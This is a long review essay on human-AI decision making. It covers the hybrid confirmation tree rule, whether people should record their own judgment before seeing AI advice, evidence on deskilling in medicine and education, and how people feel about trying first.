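Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. Under this rule, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and the second person's answer is final.

The researchers took 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people from earlier experiments and calculated what this rule would have produced with every possible pair of people. Nobody worked under the rule itself. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, identifying growths during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

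The rule was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average. The difference ranged from almost nothing for beer reviews to 6.6 points for hotel reviews. When the AI was right, the rule did 10.4 points better than advised people, but when the AI was wrong, it did 11.9 points worse. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The switching formula shows where the lead comes from.

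| Who settles a disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | Gain over one unaided person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 4.5 points |
| A second person, judging alone | 71% | 53% | 8.0 points |
| Always the AI | 100% | 100% | 8 points |

When the AI was wrong, the second person sided with it more than half the time, probably because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. By this rough calculation, the rule did no better on average than accepting the AI's answer.

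It also needs more people. The average number of people per case ranged from 1.20 for expert colonoscopists to 1.49 for hotel reviews, so 100 cases would need 20 to 49 extra readings. Berger and colleagues suggest giving these to the most experienced staff, who would then see only the contested cases.

Explaining the AI's advice narrowed the gap, but the rule was still clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice. It was worse in three, all about hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers.

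### Independence or an extra person?

These results don't show that judging first helps, because the study compares one person with a system that can call on two people. People recorded an answer just before seeing the advice in only three of the ten datasets. In three others, they had judged the same cases in an earlier phase or session. The remaining four have no first answers from the people who received advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated how often they switched by comparing them with people who had no AI.

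The three datasets with an immediate first answer are the most useful here, because the first person judged independently under both arrangements. The rule still led by 5.8 points for predicting arrests, 4.6 for deepfakes and 4.7 for skin cancer, although the skin cancer figure comes from only 20 dermatologists and could be chance. The first answer can't explain those leads. The arrangements differed in whether the disagreement was settled by someone reconsidering their own answer or by someone new.

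If the lead came mainly from the independence of the first answer, we would expect it to be bigger where advised people had not judged first. It averaged about 3 points in those four datasets and 5 in the three where they had. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, but it does not support judging first. A fairer test would also give the advised person a colleague to consult.

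When a veterinary radiologist and the AI disagree about a dog's heart, a colleague who hasn't seen either answer may be a better judge than she is. For this to work, she has to record her own answer before seeing the AI's and let the colleague make the final decision.

### What changes as the AI improves?

Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and that their errors are independent. The rule's accuracy is then:

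pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the second agrees with the AI's right answer. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time, the terms are 66.5%, 2.45% and 19.95%. They add up to about 89%, which is about 19 points above one person alone but 6 points below the AI alone.

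The table keeps people at 70% and improves the AI. For advised people, it assumes the same switching rates as before, 34% and 20%.

| AI alone | Advised person | Two-person rule | Share of disagreements in which the first person is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74% | 81% | 44% |
| 85% | 77% | 85% | 29% |
| 95% | 79% | 89% | 11% |

When people are 70% accurate, the rule beats the AI only if the AI is less than about 84% accurate. Even with a perfect AI, the rule would be only 91% accurate, because both people would be wrong in 9% of cases and outvote the AI. Real people and AI systems share some of their mistakes, which leaves even less room for improvement. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to six datasets, most of them different from the ten above. The rule beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but the AI alone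 beat the rule every time.

People would probably switch more often as they learned how good the AI was, so the column for advised people may be too pessimistic. An experiment with chatbots suggests that they do switch more, but still not enough. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, along with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Some people answered before using the chatbot, and others could use it immediately. Those who answered first then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

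*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from the people who answered first. With GPT-4o's help, these people were 85.1% accurate, while GPT-4o alone was 88.4% accurate. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they ended up with its answer 70% of the time. A rule that weighed each person's stated confidence against GPT-4o's record on the question would have chosen GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of these disagreements and been 87.7% accurate overall.

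With the weaker model, people scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. This time the calculated rule did 1.4 points worse than the people. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read the chatbot's reasoning and catch some of its mistakes, while the rule used only two numbers.

Stubbornness explains only part of the shortfall with GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that people got wrong when using GPT-4o, even though it always answered them correctly when given the full text. It had given people the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. People often asked a slightly different question or left out information that it needed.

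In *ChatBench*, answering first may also have made people's results depend less on which AI they had. The two models were 25 points apart by themselves, but the gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered first. If the difference between 9 and 5 isn't chance, answering first would protect people from a poor AI but lose some of the benefit of a good one.

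### How often do people add something?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports.

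Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers' update on generative AI, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers. Both meta-analyses pool many ways of working with AI, so we can't tell from their averages whether judging first makes the shortfall larger or smaller.

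AI now outperforms professionals on some of the tasks where designers propose that people judge first. AI alone scored higher than the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, and higher than the radiologists who read prostate scans. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Information that the AI lacked did help the radiologists. A vet who has examined the dog may have such information, but a radiologist who sees only the same X-ray as the AI has less to add.

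People can sometimes improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people checking whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers who used it were more accurate than the AI on most of them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people playing a quiz guessed first and could then switch to an AI's answer. Alone, they were right slightly more than a third of the time, and the best AI on each team was right about three quarters of the time. Their teams reached 81.7%. The players saw answers from two AI systems, though, so some of the gain may have come from choosing between them.

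Even where people can add something to the AI's judgment, they may not be needed on every case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public checked statements based on Wikipedia. They were right 68.9% of the time alone and 72.3% with GPT-4o's estimate, while GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its estimate. It was almost the same, at 74.7%, when those people didn't see the estimate.

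In the August 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol got 86.4% of statements right with web access. The paper predicts that people would still do better than Sol on 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but by such small margins that the best combination would barely beat leaving everything to the AI. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher, since 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answer keys.

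Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that the best possible way of combining people's estimates with GPT-4o's would score 75.3%. People gave these estimates after seeing the AI's. The gain over 74.9% is so small that collecting such estimates seems hardly worthwhile, but the calculation doesn't show what an independent first answer could add.

### Reasons to ask for a first answer anyway

One argument for judging first is that even a very good AI sometimes fails, and a person who hasn't seen its answer may notice. But it is hard to tell when the person is right. If a radiologist is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, they would disagree in 32% of cases, and she would be right in only 11% of those. If she overruled the AI every time, her final accuracy would be 70%, the same as without it. To catch the AI's rare failures, she therefore needs more than disagreement, such as a clear reason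 that a colleague can check.

First answers are more useful for noticing that the AI has become less accurate overall. Suppose a clinic buys a new X-ray machine and the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 75% without anyone realising. If the radiologists judge first, their disagreement with the AI should rise from 32% to 40%. Over 1,000 images, that is 400 disagreements instead of 320, too large a change to be chance. If they saw the advice first and usually copied it, the rate might barely change. But over 100 images, the same rise could easily be chance, so this method detects a lasting fault much better than a brief one.

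An independent answer may also matter most when the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it got right. On those it got wrong, accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People often adopted the AI's wrong answers, which is a reason to worry about early advice, but they were no less accurate with the advice than without it.

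The other main argument is about accountability. Berger and colleagues point out that the law can hold an expert responsible for a decision but not an algorithm, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. A recorded first answer is evidence that someone examined the case instead of just approving the AI's output. But that doesn't necessarily mean this person should make the final decision. In the example where the AI is 95% accurate, a person who decides with its advice would make 21 mistakes per 100 cases, while the AI alone would make 5. A patient might reasonably prefer the lower error rate to a clearer record of who was responsible.

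Judging first can also take more time, although physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial were not clearly slower when they judged first. The fact-checkers spent about 48 seconds on a statement without the AI's estimate and 45 with it. Passing only the uncertain statements to people cut the average to 20 seconds per statement.

A clinic that has a radiologist judge first mainly to check the AI doesn't need her to do so for every image. It could choose one image in ten at random, hide the AI's answer on those until she has entered her own, and show the advice from the start on the rest. The clinic would take longer to notice a lasting fault in the AI, but any loss of time or accuracy from judging first would affect only a tenth of the cases. The radiologist would also get much less practice at working alone, which matters if the clinic wants her to keep that skill.

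## Does trying first protect skill when people use AI?

Trying first might protect skill, but the evidence is limited. Students who let a chatbot solve their practice problems can later do worse on their own than students who never had one. In one experiment, AI explanations helped people most if they had tried the problem first. Experiments that only made people wait for the AI have had mixed results. Professionals mostly need to keep a skill they already have, and nobody seems to have tested whether making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice helps them keep it.

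### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others could also use "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which also ran on GPT-4 but had the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

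| Average score | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any help available | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, alone | 32% | 27% | 32% |

(The AI columns add the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average without AI.)

Students who had practised with GPT Base scored about 5 points (0.19 standard deviations) lower on the exam than students who had practised without AI, but did not think they had learned less.

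GPT Base got problems right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" But its logical mistakes, its most common kind, did not clearly lower students' scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers think students did worse on the exam mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did less of the thinking themselves.

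This is good evidence that getting answers from an AI can harm learning, but it doesn't show that students should try first. Students with GPT Tutor could ask for a hint immediately. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways: it had the correct solutions, and it withheld them from students. We can't tell how much each difference contributed. The teacher had also explained the topic before students practiced, whereas in productive failure students attempt problems before the lesson.

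*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) suggests that using AI may also make people give up more easily. In one of its experiments, 104 people could use GPT-5 on five reading questions and then had to answer three more alone, while 97 others never had it.

### AI doesn't always harm learning

The Turkish result is atypical. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, averaged the results of 14 other studies and found that AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. But many researchers in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average may overstate the benefit of ordinary chatbots.

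In their own experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 7 percentage points higher on a test right afterwards and 4 points higher a week later, when nobody had AI. The 4-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

How students used the AI may matter more than whether they had it. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things, but a few had it write the essay. Graders rated these few students' essays far above those of students without AI. A week later, when they had to write alone, they no longer had an advantage. This evidence is weak because the students chose how to use the AI, and only about seven used it purely to do the work.

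Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are more informative. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steering improved later test scores. In one of the four, students who used GPT Tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those who used GPT Base. In another, by Kreijkes and colleagues, students who had to take notes while using the AI scored 0.13 to 0.14 higher. We would expect this if producing something yourself helps you remember it. In one of the remaining two, students learned no more from a tutor that gave structured help than from ChatGPT. In the other, students given written guidance pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't improve.

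### Does it matter when the help arrives?

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct support for trying first. Its 1,200 participants practised high-school maths problems and then answered similar new ones without help. Some had to attempt each practice problem before seeing the correct answer, and others after. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4.

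People learned more when they saw an explanation, and the benefit was largest for those who had attempted the problem first. This fits the idea that an attempt prepares people to learn from what follows. But GPT-4 had written the explanations in advance, so participants couldn't ask it to solve the next problem. The experiment therefore shows how to get more from an explanation, and is weaker evidence on whether trying first protects skill when people can use a chatbot at any time.

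In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some people explanations with arithmetic mistakes or wrong final answers. These people still learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, though less than those who saw correct explanations. Bad explanations may therefore harm learning less than one would expect, at least in maths, where people can check some of the steps.

The help that follows an attempt also matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools. Every pupil tried each question first and got help only after a wrong answer. Some got a hint written in advance for their particular mistake. Others chatted with a human tutor, or with an AI whose messages a human tutor checked and could rewrite.

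When pupils then moved on to a new topic, they got the first question right 56% of the time after a hint, 61% after help from a human tutor and 66% after help from the supervised AI. The gap between the two kinds of tutoring could be chance, but the AI's advantage over the hint is much clearer. Pupils seem to learn more from an attempt when a human or AI tutor then works through the mistake with them. The trial can't show whether they would have learned less if they had got help before trying.

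### Waiting for the AI

Other researchers have tested a simpler rule that lets people use a chatbot freely after a delay. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected the delay to help. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test in which they earned money for each right answer. One group had only the text, another could also use an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before they could use the tutor. Nobody had the text or the tutor during the test.

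Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it. Students who had to wait for it scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper's abstract says that students with unrestricted access did "significantly" better than those with restricted access, but the p-value is 0.066, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The experiment therefore doesn't support delaying access, and it provides only weak evidence that the delay did harm.

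The delay didn't help, perhaps partly because students hardly needed it. Those who could use the tutor from the start read for nearly six minutes before asking it anything, then used it more as time went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Fischer and colleagues think the wait disrupted studying because students couldn't clear up confusing points as they came to them.

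The students who waited also had the tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25, so they may have learned less because they had less help. They spent the ten-minute wait reading, with no problem to attempt, and could not take notes, so we can learn something about waiting from the experiment but very little about trying first.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, studied when people had access to a chatbot separately from how long they had it. They asked 393 people to imagine being city councillors who had to accept or reject a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. People had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay explaining their decision. Some had a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some never. Afterwards, they summarised as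 many of the documents as they could remember.

When people had 30 minutes, those who never had the chatbot remembered the most and those who had it throughout remembered the least. People who had it only at the end scored in between, and did not differ reliably from any other group. The fairest test of timing compares them with people who had it only at the beginning, since both groups had ten minutes of access. Those with access at the end remembered 2.56 documents and those with access at the beginning remembered 2.23, a difference that could easily be chance. Timing also made no clear difference to how well people could tell true statements about the documents from false ones.

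With only 10 minutes, the groups remembered about equally little. But people who had the chatbot early wrote much better essays, scoring 3.8 points against 1.9 for those who had to wait for it. For someone in a hurry, trying first may lead to worse work without improving memory.

*Access Timing as Scaffolding* tried to adapt the delay to each student. In the study, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and answered questions on each, getting each one right before seeing the next. Some always had a chatbot, some never did, and for the rest a program decided when to unlock it. The researchers had trained this program on simulated students, rewarding it for waiting until a student had struggled. After an unrelated drawing exercise, everyone answered new questions without AI.

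| Unaided result | AI throughout | AI after a delay | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues: test score compared with no AI, in standard deviations | +0.34 | +0.13 | 0 |
| Zhi and colleagues, with 30 minutes: documents remembered, out of 7 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| *Access Timing as Scaffolding*: questions right, out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, students whose chatbot access the program controlled did better than students who always had the chatbot (d = 0.59). They were also better at judging which of their own answers were right. But they sent an average of only 2.5 messages, compared with 11 in the group that always had access, and 43% never used the chatbot. They did no better than the students without AI. The simplest explanation is that they learned more than the always-access group because they used AI less, regardless of when they got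 access.

The groups may also have differed for other reasons. Everyone in a session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so one session with unusually tired or talkative participants could have had a large effect on its group's average.

AI helped in Berlin but seemed to do harm in the other two experiments. The Berlin students were preparing for a test, so they had no task that the AI could finish for them. In the other experiments, people had to write an essay or answer questions, which they could do with the AI's help without learning much. A radiologist's work is more like the second situation, because she has to report on each X-ray.

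### Do people learn from a decision aid?

The students in these experiments knew they were there to learn or to understand a text. Someone using a decision aid is trying to make a decision, and anything she learns is incidental. Gajos and Mamykina tested incidental learning in 2022 in three experiments with their nutrition questions. The second experiment is the closest test so far of whether judging first improves unaided performance.

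In the first experiment, people saw the simulated AI's recommendation and its explanation before choosing between two meals. They made better decisions than people without help, but they did not learn. In the second experiment, people chose a meal before seeing the recommendation and explanation. The advice improved their decisions, but they still did not learn. In the third, people saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions and did better on later questions without help.

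The second result is disappointing for judging first. People guessed and then immediately saw a correct answer, the same sequence that helped people remember word pairs such as "whale–mammal". The difference may be that here they needed to learn the nutritional fact in the explanation, since the right answer to one question, such as "the meal on the left", is no use for the next. Someone who had already chosen could compare her answer with the AI's and skip the explanation, while people in the third experiment needed the explanation to answer at all.

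Each person got help with a given fact only once, so the experiments could have missed a small amount of learning. Still, the results suggest that recording an answer doesn't by itself make people think about what they see next. A radiologist who enters "no" and then sees "72%" has even less to learn from, because she can't tell from the number what she missed.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the explanation instead, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Most AI explanations give reasons only for the AI's own choice. Theirs explained why that choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved the decisions people later made without AI more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy while people were using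 the AI.

This is much like the teaching phase of productive failure, except that the software predicted the likely mistake, so people didn't have to record an answer first. Recording one could make the comparison more precise, since the software could then use the person's actual answer instead of a prediction.

### Doctors who work with AI every day

Students are acquiring new knowledge, but the worry about professionals is that they will lose a skill they spent years building. Researchers call this loss deskilling.

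The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The doctors then used it for some patients and not for others.

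In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

But the study compared two periods, and the AI may not have been the only thing that changed between them. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have been more tired or had less time for each one.

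Another figure supports this objection. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Trials of these systems usually find that they help doctors detect more adenomas. Either the AI helped unusually little at these centres, or something about the patients or the workload had made adenomas harder to find, in which case part of the 6-point drop was not due to deskilling.

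It would also be surprising if doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies forgot how to spot an adenoma in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen, and so looked less carefully when it was off. Patients would be no better off, but a habit like that might disappear after a week without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. We can't tell from Budzyń and colleagues' data whether the doctors lost skill or just looked less carefully.

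Evidence from other professions is mixed on whether working with AI helps or hinders learning. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In a study by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar set of programming tools did substantially worse on a test without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that customer-support staff had learned from the AI that suggested their replies. None of these studies shows whether making professionals try first would help them learn more.

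### Keeping a skill is a different problem

Productive failure is a way to teach a new idea, but an experienced radiologist already knows what an enlarged heart looks like. Even students did not learn procedures any better when they tried first.

A simpler argument for having her judge first is that it gives her practice. If the AI's answer is always on the screen, she may gradually stop working out her own, and having to commit to an answer on every image keeps her doing that work. This argument holds even if she doesn't fail and gets no lesson afterwards, but only if she looks properly at the X-ray instead of just clicking an answer.

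If practice is what matters, judging first is only one way to provide it. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use autopilot less, so that they could still fly safely if it failed. A clinic could similarly switch its AI off one day a week. The radiologist would get less practice than if she judged first on every image, but she would practise under the conditions she would face if the AI broke down. She might also look harder if she knew that the AI wasn't about to catch her mistakes.

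A trainee is still learning what an enlarged heart looks like, so the research on students applies to her more directly, including the finding that students need a good explanation after their attempt. Her first answers would be most useful if a supervisor or a well-designed AI went through the mistakes with her.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned professionals to judge cases before or after seeing AI advice, had them work that way for some time, and then tested them without AI. The physicians studied by Everett and colleagues and the radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues made their final decisions while they could see the AI's advice, so those experiments could not show how either order affected participants' skills.

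Such an experiment would also need a group that worked without AI throughout, to show whether either order had reduced people's skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as big as the one in Poland, researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group. In practice they would need more, because one doctor's examinations tend to have similar results, so 820 examinations by five doctors provide much less evidence about doctors in general than 820 by fifty.

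## Do people dislike trying first, and does the dislike predict the result?

People often find it harder to try first, but they don't always dislike it. Their feelings are also a poor guide to whether it helped. Physics students have learned more from classes they liked less, while chemistry students who tried first have been more interested and more successful. People using AI advice have shown few signs that they mind trying first, although much of the evidence comes from short surveys.

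### Anger, shame and confusion

Most researchers ask students how they felt after the attempt. In a study by Kapur, for example, students who made their own attempt reported more effort and more interest in the solution than students who evaluated someone else's. For *Enriching problem-solving followed by instruction with explanatory accounts of emotions*, Sinha (2021) filmed students' faces instead.

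The 132 university students had to rank four companies using data on car sales and staff satisfaction. Everyone first worked alone for 20 minutes. For the next 20 minutes, one group carried on without help, as in ordinary productive failure. A second group could get hints towards a good solution, and a third could get hints towards poor ones. All three groups then watched the same video lesson and took a test. Software matched facial movements in the recordings, frame by frame, to 28 emotions.

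The 43 students without hints showed more shame and confusion than those with hints towards a good solution. But none of shame, confusion or interest predicted their test scores. Students who showed anger more often tended to do better on questions unlike the original problem (a correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who showed more contempt (−0.36) or disgust (−0.41) tended to do worse.

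Sinha suggests that anger drives people to overcome an obstacle, while contempt means they have decided the task isn't worth the effort. Disgust is harder to explain, because students who showed more of it did worse in this group but better in the group with hints towards poor solutions. Some of these results may be due to chance. With 28 emotions and three test scores, Sinha had at least 84 correlations to check in each group, and about four would look significant even if emotions had nothing to do with learning. Sinha reports seven significant correlations for the group without hints, three of them for disgust and its variants. People also frown when they concentrate, so the software may have labelled concentration as anger.

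To find out whether a feeling affects learning, researchers have to change it. *Shame Regulation in Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with another 132 students. The researchers first made everyone feel some shame, partly by having them recall past experiences. They then gave some students tips for keeping the feeling, some tips for reducing it, and the rest no tips. Everyone attempted a problem designed to make them fail, and then had a lesson.

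Students who kept their shame did better on a transfer question than those who reduced it, but about equally well on another unfamiliar question. They also concentrated more on the problem and more often accepted that it was supposed to be hard. Those habits could explain the benefit even if shame did not contribute. In another experiment, *Ain't that a shame*, participants learned about the circulation of the blood, and feeling ashamed generally went with learning less. The experiment didn't test productive failure, but its result is a good reason not to embarrass people in the hope that they will learn more.

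### When feelings and results agree

Trying first can also be the more popular option. In *Flipping a simulation before instruction can improve students' learning* (DeCaro, McClellan and colleagues, 2025), first-year chemistry students built atoms in an online simulation either before or after a lecture. In the first experiment, 168 students had 15 minutes for the simulation, which was too little time to finish. In the second, 357 different students had 20 minutes.

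| Simulation first, compared with lecture first | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Score on conceptual questions | About 7 points lower | 15 points higher |
| Score on a transfer question | No clear difference | 19 points higher |
| Curiosity, from 1 to 5 | 0.21 lower | 0.21 higher |
| Interest, from 1 to 5 | No clear difference | 0.20 higher |
| Feeling of competence, from 1 to 5 | No clear difference | 0.26 higher |
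| Mental effort | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Students filled in the survey before the test, so their scores can't have influenced their ratings. In both experiments, the more curious group also understood the concepts better. But these are group averages, so the most curious students within each group may not have learned the most.

DeCaro and colleagues think the extra five minutes made the difference, because students need time to notice how the particles behave. That is plausible, but they didn't randomly assign students to the shorter or longer activity. Students who had the lecture first also got the extra time in the second experiment, yet they scored lower on the conceptual questions than lecture-first students in the first experiment, so the students in the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

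A survey that asks only about enjoyment can miss problems with trying first. *Exploratory learning for Python error messages* (DeCaro, Bego and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 402 engineering students who had tried a programming activity before or after being taught. Those who tried first felt less competent and more aware of gaps in their knowledge, and the researchers' earlier work had found that they also scored lower on a test. Yet their average rating for interest and enjoyment was 3.57 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.66 from students who were taught first.

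### Learning more but feeling that you learned less

Physics students gave the opposite result from the chemistry students. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) studied 149 students in introductory courses at Harvard. They randomly split each course into two groups for two classes. One group had an active class on how objects stay balanced, then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on balance, then an active class on fluids.

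Both kinds of class used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students worked on each problem in small groups, with some help from the instructor, before seeing the same solution. At the end of every class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

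Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, the average student in an active class outscored about 68% of students in a lecture, but rated their own learning lower than about 71% of them did.

This experiment compared active classes, where students tried each problem before seeing its solution, with lectures, where students didn't try the problems. It didn't test whether trying before instruction differs from trying after it. Students in the active classes might have felt just as frustrated if they had tried the problems after a lecture.

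The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook a smooth explanation for learning. Students who rated the instructor as more effective felt they had learned more, and once the researchers accounted for those ratings, whether the class was active no longer affected how much students felt they had learned. Students who already knew more physics were better at judging how much they had learned. A radiologist has far more experience in her field than these students had in physics, but she may still misjudge a new way of working if she rarely finds out which of her answers were right.

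The active classes were both more frustrating and more effective on average, but that doesn't mean the frustration caused the learning. A student who felt completely lost in an active class may really not have understood the material.

Explaining the purpose of the effort may make people more willing to put up with it. Early in a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes describing these results. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they had come to see active learning as more effective, and 75% said the talk had helped them feel better about it. There was no comparison class without the talk, so some students might have changed their minds anyway.

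### Misjudging a wrong guess

*Making related errors facilitates learning, but learners do not know it* reports that participants didn't realise guessing had helped them, even after they had remembered more of the word pairs they guessed wrongly.

*The benefit of generating errors during learning* found the same with unfamiliar English words and foreign vocabulary. Participants guessed the meanings of some words before seeing the correct ones. They read other words together with their meanings, or picked a meaning from a list before seeing the answer. They remembered a meaning best after making a wrong guess of their own, but were "strikingly unaware" of this. Picking a wrong meaning from the list helped less than producing one, which is a concern for any decision aid that asks only for a yes or no.

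People can fail to see the benefit of guessing without finding it unpleasant. *Selective effects of errorful generation on recognition memory* found that guessing made participants more eager to know the answer, though not more surprised by it. Someone could be curious about an answer and still think that guessing it was a waste of time.

Ratings at the end of a session may also come too early to reflect any benefit of trying first. In *Investigating the Use of Productive Failure as a Design Paradigm* (2024), a small study of 20 people learning to program in Python, those who tried first did no better initially but did better on the same tasks two weeks later.

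### What do people using AI think?

The clearest complaint about judging first comes from the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. People found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, but did not clearly trust or like them less. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, nearly all the physicians enjoyed using the AI system, whether they judged first or saw its advice first.

These results suggest that people can accept judging first, but neither shows that they like it as much as seeing the advice immediately. When nearly everyone answers favourably, a survey is unlikely to detect a difference. Each physician also worked in only one order, so none could say which they preferred. They may have been rating the chatbot more than the order.

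What people do is often more informative than what they say. In a study by Hussein Keke and colleagues, participants almost never skipped the optional first answer to the puzzles. People seem less willing to take an extra step to get advice. When participants in a study by Kokje and colleagues had to request advice to see it, they usually didn't.

Waiting for an AI tutor didn't put off the Berlin students in Fischer and colleagues' study, who sent a burst of questions once they could use it. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, 43% of the delayed group never used the chatbot, and the reason is less clear. Some may have lost patience with it, while others may have managed without help.

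A radiologist with a hundred images to read has more reason to hurry than a paid volunteer with two puzzles. If she just clicked "no" and moved on, the software would still record the first step as complete.

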